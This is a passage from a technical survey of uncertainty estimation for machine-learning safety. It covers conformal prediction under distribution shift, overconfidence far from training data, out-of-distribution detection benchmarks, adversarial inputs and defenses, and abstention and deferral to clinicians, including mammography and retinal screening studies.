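where $K$ is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking by confidence when one case is removed. With 999 held-out cases, a limit of 10% and an average $K$ of 5, this is 0.9 percentage points. The derivation measures this excess as a share of all cases. To bound the error rate among the answers alone, one has to divide it by the answer rate, a step that the paper's corollary omits. A model that answers half the cases would need an allowance of 1.8 points.

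### Weights for a changed population

Premise 3 concerns inputs unlike the training data, where exchangeability usually fails. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the method to one kind of change, in which the mix of inputs differs but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Each held-out case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in deployment}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

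Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 held-out patients are under 60, but only half the patients at a new clinic are. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones, so each older patient counts four times as much as a younger one. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's weight, assigned to an infinite score. In experiments on airfoil noise, a deliberate shift lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals to 82%, and weighting restored it to about 91%.

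Unequal weights leave less usable data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which gives 64 for the 100 patients in this example. This number shrinks as the populations differ more. If the new patient's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found that a weighted method returned infinite intervals for 85% of the points under the most severe shifts tested, and that knowing the exact weights did not help.

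A developer rarely knows the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and using its predicted odds as weights. This requires unlabeled deployment inputs and becomes difficult when inputs have many dimensions, as photographs do. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard guarantee also assumes that the deployment population does not depend on the calibration data. That assumption fails if, for example, a laboratory uses the calibrated model to choose its next experiments. If the relation between inputs and answers changes, as when a new disease causes familiar symptoms, weighting by inputs cannot correct the sets or reveal the problem.

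### Whether a large set is safe

A large set correctly shows that the model cannot narrow down the answer. Whether this prevents harm depends on premise 4, that a safer action exists and someone takes it. A car that receives an interval of 10 to 80 meters for an obstacle can brake as if it were 10 meters away. But if most intervals are that wide, the car will brake constantly, and its designers will be tempted to make it ignore them. A doctor who receives a list of every disease the hospital treats learns only that the model cannot help. Coverage is therefore informative only alongside the size of the sets. In engineering, for example, Lawal and colleagues report that Gaussian processes reached full coverage under shift with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity they were predicting.

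A set also leaves out how likely each answer is and how much harm ignoring it would cause. A patient whose set is {indigestion, heart attack} needs urgent tests even if a heart attack is much less likely. A doctor weighing the two still needs calibrated probabilities.

Large sets can also compensate for errors in small ones. Suppose a model lists all ten possible diagnoses for 300 of 1,000 patients and gives a single diagnosis for the other 700. The 300 long lists always contain the correct diagnosis, so overall coverage reaches 90% even if only 600 of the 700 single diagnoses are right. If a hospital set the error allowance at 10%, sent the 300 unclear cases to a specialist and acted on the single diagnoses, it would still be wrong about 14% of the patients it treated using the model's diagnosis. To limit that error rate, it would have to calibrate on the cases where the model gives a single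 diagnosis.

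## Unfamiliar inputs and distribution shift

A conformal guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a temperature fitted on held-out examples has the same limitation. But Premise 3 of the safety argument requires that, even on inputs unlike the training data, the uncertainty estimates are higher where the model is more often wrong and a given value means the same thing as it does on familiar inputs.

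### What can change

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of the inputs and $p(y \mid x)$ the chance of each answer for a given input. A model in use can meet three kinds of change:

- Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ alone. A hospital admits older patients than before, but patients with the same measurements still face the same risks.
- Conditional shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. A gas sensor ages, so the same reading now corresponds to a different concentration.
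- New classes put the right answer outside the model's list. A classifier of cats and dogs receives a bird.

Under covariate shift the model may still be right, so a good uncertainty estimate should rise only as far as accuracy falls. When an input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, every answer it can give is wrong, and it can only be safe by declining to answer. Conditional shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs can look exactly as they did before, so only new labeled cases would reveal it.

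The difficulty of an unusual input depends on where the training data lie. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) gives the example of a two-class model with a single input variable. If the training data lie close to the boundary between the classes, the model learns where the boundary is and classifies distant inputs easily. If the training data lie only at the two extremes, the model has to guess where the boundary is and does badly on new inputs in the middle. An alarm based on distance from the training data could therefore go off for inputs that are easy to classify.

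### Confidence far from the data

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of their answers far from the data. For almost every input $x$,

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k\, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

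where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ after multiplying every value in the input by $\alpha$.

This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rates in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

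Suppose the logit gap in a two-class network grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance. The confidence is 0.88 at 20 units, 0.993 at 50 and 0.99995 at 100. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ only doubles the distances at which the network reaches these values. An ensemble's average confidence stays lower if its members end up predicting different classes, but it also approaches 1 if they all predict the same one.

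Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples and approach zero far from all of them. Each of the $K$ class probabilities then approaches $1/K$. DUQ and SNGP apply a similar idea to learned features.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. In an experiment with random noise images, reaching 99.9% confidence required multiplying the pixel values by a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the experimenters forced the values back into that range, ordinary networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

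Medical records have no such limits, since a typing error or a change of units can multiply a value by 1,000. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from patients' first 48 hours of data. They then multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the uncertainty estimates separated the altered records from the originals. For most methods, including dropout and ordinary ensembles, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below 0.5, so the most extreme records received the most confident predictions.

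Among the neural predictors, only Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble that pulls its members toward random draws from the prior avoided this. But Bayes by Backprop predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62, against 0.85 for the ordinary network. A hospital could catch such errors more simply by checking that each value lies in a plausible range.

### Corrupted photographs, new topics and scrambled categories

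In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how uncertainty estimates behave as conditions gradually worsen. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a text classifier on topics it had not been trained on, and randomly replaced categories in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements.

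On ordinary test images, the methods had similarly low expected calibration errors. The table gives the ECE across the 80 altered versions, so a quarter of them had an ECE above the upper quartile. The ensemble has ten members:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
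| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

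Every method got worse as the corruption increased, and the ranking changed. Dropout had a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but the ensemble's was clearly lower at the upper quartile. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had an ECE close to dropout's and well below the ordinary network's, but it rose from 2.2% at the lower quartile to 18.0% at the upper one. Temperature scaling uses a constant that corrects the overconfidence measured on clean images, and the method does not adjust this constant when accuracy drops.

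Under medium and strong corruption, networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the ordinary ones. Abe and colleagues found that one larger network can match an ensemble, but they tested this on a milder shift. Their finding may therefore not extend to badly damaged images. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

The results on other data are less consistent. On the advertisements, temperature scaling worsened the ordinary network's median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the ensemble was no better than the ordinary network, at 10.0%. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 8.5%. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images but had the best Brier score under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or the advertisements, and they warn that rankings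 on digits do not predict rankings elsewhere.

They also trained classifiers to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes the networks had never seen. Even with the ensemble, which did best, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Errors on the unfamiliar sequences were unavoidable because the classifiers had to choose one of their ten classes, but they could have given those predictions low confidence and often did not.

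### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

Averaging over all plausible networks can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, even though it should help most where the data leave many possibilities open. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a Bayesian average computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was right 44% of the time on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, against 69% for a single ordinary network. On clean images, the Bayesian average had been more than 5 points better.

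In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels near the edge of every training image are black, which the network receives as zero. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on any training prediction, so its posterior equals its prior. Each network in the Bayesian average therefore has a random value for that weight. When noise brightens the edges of a new image, these random weights affect the predictions.

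Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes useless weights toward zero, so a single network ignores the bright edges. The members of a deep ensemble also ignore them, because each is trained in the ordinary way. Dropout and SWAG stay close to an ordinarily trained solution too. All three methods are protected in this case because they approximate the posterior poorly.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, which is common in images because neighboring pixels tend to match. Noise breaks such patterns, while rotating or stretching an image mostly preserves them, so noise harmed the Bayesian average most. With a convolutional network for digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on brightened and foggy images, while the deep ensemble stayed above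 90% accuracy.

A prior that gives little variance to weights in these uninformative directions made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, though they remained worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The experiments used small networks because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes a lot of computation, and they mainly concern accuracy. A model that errs more often under shift can still be safe if its confidence falls enough, but a large drop in accuracy leaves an operator with many more cases to check.

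Slavutsky and Blei point out another limitation, which is that a standard posterior depends only on the training data, so an unfamiliar input does not change which networks count as plausible. Those networks' predictions for the input may still differ, but nothing ensures that they do. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that also depends on the new input, and they fit it using small random samples of the training set to imitate shifts. They report better uncertainty estimates than existing methods. However, these samples cannot include conditions missing from the training set, so the approach probably works best when the mix of familiar inputs changes.

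### Engineering models beyond their training range

Lawal and colleagues studied changes that engineers actually face, rather than artificial ones such as blurred photographs. They used prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Their seven datasets cover concrete strength, building heating needs, power plant output, yacht hull resistance, ship turbine wear, the remaining life of jet engines and air-quality sensor readings.

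The study compared 12 methods at three levels of shift. The lowest level is a random split, where the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. Under soft shift, the two populations overlap in different proportions. Under hard shift, the test cases come from conditions that are rare or absent in the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, air temperatures higher than any on record, or a new kind of engine fault.

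The figures below are average coverage over the seven datasets. The subgroup column shows the group of cases with the lowest coverage, and the width is a share of the whole range of the quantity being predicted:

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Variational inference | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
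| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
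| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered cases only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

On the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the cases in every dataset. Under hard shift, coverage for the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%. An engineer expecting one miss in 20 cases would instead get between 5 and 12. The test for differences in overall interval quality found no method that was consistently best, although seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

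The failures had three main causes. Methods based on decision trees cannot follow a trend beyond the range of their training data. In the building dataset, heating needs rise with the share of glass in the walls, and the training data stopped at 25%. For buildings with 40% glass, two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square meter, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all the tree-based methods. The conformal correction could not help because it widened the intervals by an amount learned from data on which the predictions were accurate.

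Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but how fast they do so depends on the designer's choice of kernel, the formula for how similar nearby outputs should be. Validation on the training population does not show which kernel will work best on unfamiliar inputs. Choosing the kernel this way lowered the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on the ship's turbine and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the buildings.

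Under hard shift, deep ensembles failed in the most useful way because their members still tended to disagree more where they were more wrong. The median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, which partly supports premise 1. But the members did not disagree enough, and the intervals covered only 60% of the cases, so premise 2 did not hold. A few labeled cases from the new conditions might be enough to rescale the intervals, though the study did not test this.

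Under hard shift, the weighted conformal method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases, rising to 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay entirely outside the training range. An infinite interval is the right response when the calibration data contain no information about the new region, but someone else must then make the decision. The finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, the method gave them for only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and they contained the true value in 67% of those.

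For the engines and the air sensor, by contrast, the main change is in the relation between inputs and answers (conditional shift). Average coverage for the 11 methods was 0.81 on these two datasets, against 0.46 on the other five. But prediction errors grew only 1.4-fold and 2-fold on these datasets, compared with 70-fold for the yachts, and coverage tended to fall furthest where errors grew most, so the higher coverage doesn't show that conditional shift is milder in general. On the air sensor, conformalized quantile regression covered 0.86 to 0.93 of the hours in each month from December to March, and the Gaussian process only 0.69 to 0.74. Tests on the months before December had not indicated that the Gaussian process would do this poorly.

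The coverage guarantee can fail even on a new machine of a familiar type. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on measurements from engines that also appeared in the training data, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 points, and by up to 12 points in the worst-covered group. The calibration errors were too small because the model had been trained on data from the same engines. Using separate engines for training and calibration avoided this.

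These are small models trained on at most 3,000 rows, and three of the datasets come from simulators, so the exact figures may not carry over to large networks. But the central difficulty is the same at any size, because intervals in a region with no training or calibration data depend on the method's built-in assumptions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If an uncertainty estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could identify those inputs and withhold the prediction. Most detectors compute a score from a trained network and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing among detectors, describes the main families.

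The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the same as the confidence. It treats any doubtful answer as a sign of novelty, and it cannot distinguish logits of 3 and 1 from logits of −7 and −9. The energy score can, because it uses the overall size of the logits:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is 3.1 for the first pair and −6.9 for the second, and a low score marks an input as unfamiliar. But in a ReLU network, the leading logit can keep growing as inputs move away from the training data, which makes those inputs look more and more familiar by this score.

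Feature-distance scores ignore the logits. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then measures the distance from the new input's features $\phi(x)$ to the nearest mean:

$$D(x) = \min_k\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 5 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to $D$ in the first direction and 1 in the second. Nearest-neighbor methods instead use the distance to the closest training examples, so they don't assume that each class forms a single cluster.

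### What the detection benchmarks show

*OpenOOD* (2022) brought 35 methods into one benchmark and separated near from far cases. A near case shows a new class in a familiar style, such as a CIFAR-100 photograph given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. A far case also looks obviously different from the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a test in which the detector must reject new classes but still accept altered pictures of known ones, which was very difficult for every method tested. The test matters for safety because a car's detector is of little use if it rejects every foggy image, even if it also rejects every unknown object.

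In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder set of near cases from mistakes in ImageNet. Some of ImageNet's validation images show nothing from its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labeled as an electric ray. They examined 2,597 suspicious images and kept the 655 that they could confidently assign to a class outside the 1,000. These images went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so a detector can't pick them out by photographic style.

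Researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the best combination, which used a relative of the Mahalanobis method, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. The researchers also tested models that compare images with text, but no combination accepted less than 51%. People had already mistaken these unfamiliar images for known classes, so the figures describe a difficult case rather than the average unfamiliar photograph.

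Such a detector would be hard to use where new classes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a detector that misses 64.4% of unfamiliar images catches 36 of them but also flags 495 familiar ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

Results also depend on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same 50-layer network, which differed only in their training recipe. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection worked on it, and many detectors got worse with recipes other than the standard one. A developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate therefore has to test the detector again. *SABRE* likewise says that researchers often assume benchmark results will remain stable in deployment.

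Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a poorer record outside image classification. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, after withholding types of material such as nitrides from training. Across 264 settings, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance. To find out why, they trained simple classifiers on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials. In some settings the classifiers separated the two groups well, so the networks' features contained information that the detectors did not use. In many others even the classifiers failed, which suggests that the network had discarded whatever made the new materials different.

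This is less of a safety problem than it sounds because in 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were no less accurate on the withheld materials, so an alarm would have served little purpose. Distance and density scores worked better where the errors had grown more. When Yu and colleagues used the scores to decide which predictions to reject, the improvement over random choice was between 14% and 37% of what a perfect ranking of the errors would give. This helps somewhat, but most of the bad predictions would still get through.

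### Patients who differ from the training population

Ulmer and colleagues also tested changes in the patient population. They removed groups from the training data, such as newborns, emergency admissions, or patients with epilepsy or kidney failure, then checked whether the uncertainty estimates could be used to detect them. No method reliably detected any group except newborns, who differed from the other patients in the largest share of measurements. Simple models of the data's density did somewhat better than the neural predictors' uncertainty estimates, but they were also unreliable for the other groups.

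Failing to notice a group matters when the model predicts poorly for it, as it did for emergency admissions. The AUROC for predicting deaths was between 0.71 and 0.74 for these patients, compared with 0.85 for patients in general, and the uncertainty estimates were barely better than chance at recognizing them. Doctors would have received worse predictions with no warning until they had treated enough patients to reveal the pattern.

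Ulmer and colleagues explain this by the shape of a classifier's decision regions, which extend indefinitely into areas without data. Combining several models widens the region of uncertainty where their boundaries cross, but the models still all agree over large areas. The unfamiliar groups may also be scattered among ordinary patients, differing in many measurements but not in those the network relies on most. Given these results, fairly good calibration on the corrupted photographs in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark is not evidence that a method will recognize a new kind of patient.

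### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can also deliberately alter an input so that the network is both wrong and confident. Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks on noise altered in this way. The networks' average confidence was 100%, and the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish the noise from real images was between 0.00 and 0.04. An AUROC near zero means that confidence was almost always higher for the noise, so a low-confidence warning would flag the real images first.

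They tested two defenses. One adds noise images to the training data and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. The other does the same with the most misleading noise it can find at each training step. These are the AUROCs for recognizing altered inputs by their low confidence:

| Training data | Altered noise: no defense | Noise training | Worst-case training | Altered real images: no defense | Noise training | Worst-case training |
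|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| House numbers | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Worst-case training almost completely solved the problem it was designed for, with little loss of accuracy. It helped much less with altered versions of real images, which are the more likely threat, and on CIFAR-100 the uncertainty estimate still tended to be lower for altered images than for the originals. The benefit for ordinary unfamiliar images was also uneven. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 on house numbers but stayed at about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training data.

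More recent work tries to protect the detector instead of retraining the network. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) argue in *TriScore* that a detector relying on one signal is fragile, because an alteration can change the network's answer without changing that signal. Their detector combines the energy score with two others, which measure how easily the answer changes near the decision boundary and whether it stays the same when the image is transformed. In a comparison with 15 other detectors on four image networks, it had the best average AUROC.

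The attacks in that test were not adapted to the new detector. An attacker who knew how it worked could try to manipulate all three signals at once, and the good test result gives little indication of how well the detector would resist that.

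## Abstaining and handing a case to a person

Premise 4 of the safety argument requires a safer action that someone takes. For many systems, that action is to withhold the answer and pass the case to a person. The harm from errors and the burden of handovers determine how uncertain the system must be before handing over a case is worthwhile.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 100 units, a handover costs 5 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the chance of error is $r$, answering costs $100r$ on average, which is less than 5 when $r$ is below 5%. The system should therefore answer below that threshold and hand the case over above it. With an error cost $L$ and a handover cost $\gamma$, it should answer when

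$$r < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Chow's rule for abstaining goes back to a 1957 paper on character recognition. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) derive a version for errors with different costs. The system first finds the answer with the lowest expected cost, then compares that cost with the cost of handing the case to a person.

Suppose a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a handover 1. For a patient with a 2% chance of cancer, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 2 and answering "cancer" 9.8. Both are higher than 1, so the system should hand the case over, even though it is 98% confident that the patient is healthy. It should answer "healthy" only if the chance of cancer is below 1%, and "cancer" only if it is above 90%.

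### Error rate and answer rate

Selective prediction means letting a model abstain. Researchers evaluate it using the answer rate and the error rate among the answers given. Raising the confidence required to answer lowers the answer rate, and it should also lower the error rate if the model is generally more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers plot the two rates against each other to show the available trade-offs.

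Take the informative model from the calibration example, with accurate confidences of 0.99 on 800 easy questions and 0.54 on 200 hard ones. With the costs of 100 and 5, the choices are:

| Policy | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Answer the easy questions | 80% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Hand everything over | 0% | – | 5 |

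Chow's rule selects the policy with the lowest loss. If the model's confidence on the hard questions were 0.97 instead of 0.54, the curve would be the same, but under the rule the model would answer every question, for a loss of 10.

*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 76 papers on neural networks that can abstain. Most set a threshold after training. Others train the network to abstain, either by adding an extra "reject" class or by giving it a second output that decides whether to answer. SelectiveNet uses a second output. Its loss counts errors only on the examples it accepts and adds a penalty if its answer rate falls below a target, because otherwise it could avoid errors by answering almost nothing. A third output must answer every training example, so that the network still learns from the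 ones it rejects. The designer must choose the target answer rate before training, whereas an operator can move an ordinary threshold at any time.

### Scoring estimates by the decisions they improve

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it. The area depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, so it is the same for the model that reports 0.54 for the hard questions and the one that reports 0.97. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw. They propose averaging the cost of a system's decisions over a range of handover costs, with a setting $n$ that controls the weight of each handover cost.

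In a two-class problem, an answer with 50% confidence gets a penalty of 1, whether it is right or wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 3.4 if $n$ is 0 and 3.2 if $n$ is 1. At 99.9% confidence, these penalties rise to 12.4 and 4.0. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) examines which existing measures rank models by how useful their decisions are. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, it proves that the expected calibration error (ECE) does not, however one weights the possible harms. The Brier score does, but it gives equal weight to every ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. Accuracy treats the two as equally harmful. The paper calls both assumptions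 pathological, since missing a disease is often much worse than treating a healthy person. It recommends choosing weights that reflect plausible harms. In its experiments, measures built this way consistently matched the usefulness of the resulting decisions, and conventional ones did not.

Equal weights are a reasonable choice if nobody knows the costs, so "pathological" is a strong word for them. The measure that Estienne and colleagues propose is twice the Brier score when there are two classes and $n = 1$. A more serious limitation is that both papers assign a fixed cost to a handover, although that cost depends on how often the person is wrong.

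### Referring uncertain retinal images

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues simulated referrals for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness. They trained a network on retinal photographs, tested it on 53,576 others and estimated its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

When the network referred the most uncertain 20% of the photographs, its accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when it referred 20% at random. The AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones rose from 0.889 with no referrals to 0.908 with 20% referred and 0.918 with 30%. On 1,200 photographs from a separate collection, referring 30% raised the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.968. The network's ordinary softmax output was much worse for choosing which photographs to refer. For detecting mild disease, using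 it to refer up to about 30% of them did worse than referring at random.

Referral improves accuracy but leaves most of the errors. Among 100 photographs, an accuracy of 87% means 13 errors. If the network keeps 80 and is right on 90% of them, 8 errors remain, so the 20 it refers contain only about 5 of the 13. The uncertainty estimate was also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary photographs of objects and animals often got no higher uncertainty than difficult retinal images, because the network was already unsure about many retinal images. A separate network that learned to reconstruct the features of retinal images detected unfamiliar inputs much better.

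No doctor took part in the simulation, so it measured how well the network did on the cases it did not refer, but not whether the referred patients got a correct diagnosis.

### Learning when the person is likely to be wrong

Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. Let $r_m$ be the model's chance of error on a case and $r_h$ the person's. The system should hand the case over when

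$$L\,r_m > \gamma + L\,r_h$$

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a handover a loss of 5, a model with a 15% chance of error has an expected loss of 15 when it decides alone. It should hand the case to a doctor who errs on 3% of such cases, because that lowers the expected loss to 8. If the doctor errs on 20% of them, the model should keep the case, because handing it over would raise the expected loss to 25.

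*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that decides when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician. It learns from past cases in which the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. For each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, then finds the ranges of scores in which to defer to the clinician. Because CoDoC doesn't use the image, it works with commercial models that a hospital can't modify, but it also has to treat any two patients with the same score alike.

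The largest test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers normally examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) reports in its abstract 25% fewer false positives than this procedure, no increase in missed cancers, and 66% less work for clinicians. In the preprint's detailed results, false positives fell by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

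Deferring cases to a person can fail to help when the AI system is more accurate than the person, as tests on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh show. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to chest X-rays from 23,954 people, using five commercial AI systems. It reduced false positives for three of them but brought no significant gain for the two strongest. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn directly from the test cases and use as many as ten separate ranges of scores, but there was still almost nothing to gain. The radiologists missed more cases than these two systems and raised more false alarms, and the systems' scores could not identify any group of cases in which a radiologist was a safer choice.

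These tests reused clinicians' past decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. A radiologist who receives only the difficult cases might read them more carefully or tire sooner.

Studies of other lung conditions also found benefits. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a model built to detect signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The model alone was 84.7% accurate, and physicians alone were 80.8% accurate. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model went first and deferred to a physician when uncertain, but only 82.4% when the physician went first and deferred to the model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over the model alone is uncertain.

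### A deployed screening system

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from Germany's breast screening program. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labeled an examination only when it was confident. It tagged 56.7% as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest to the radiologists without a label. If a radiologist read a highly suspicious examination as normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious region. An earlier paper, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar design on past decisions.

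After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about as many women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

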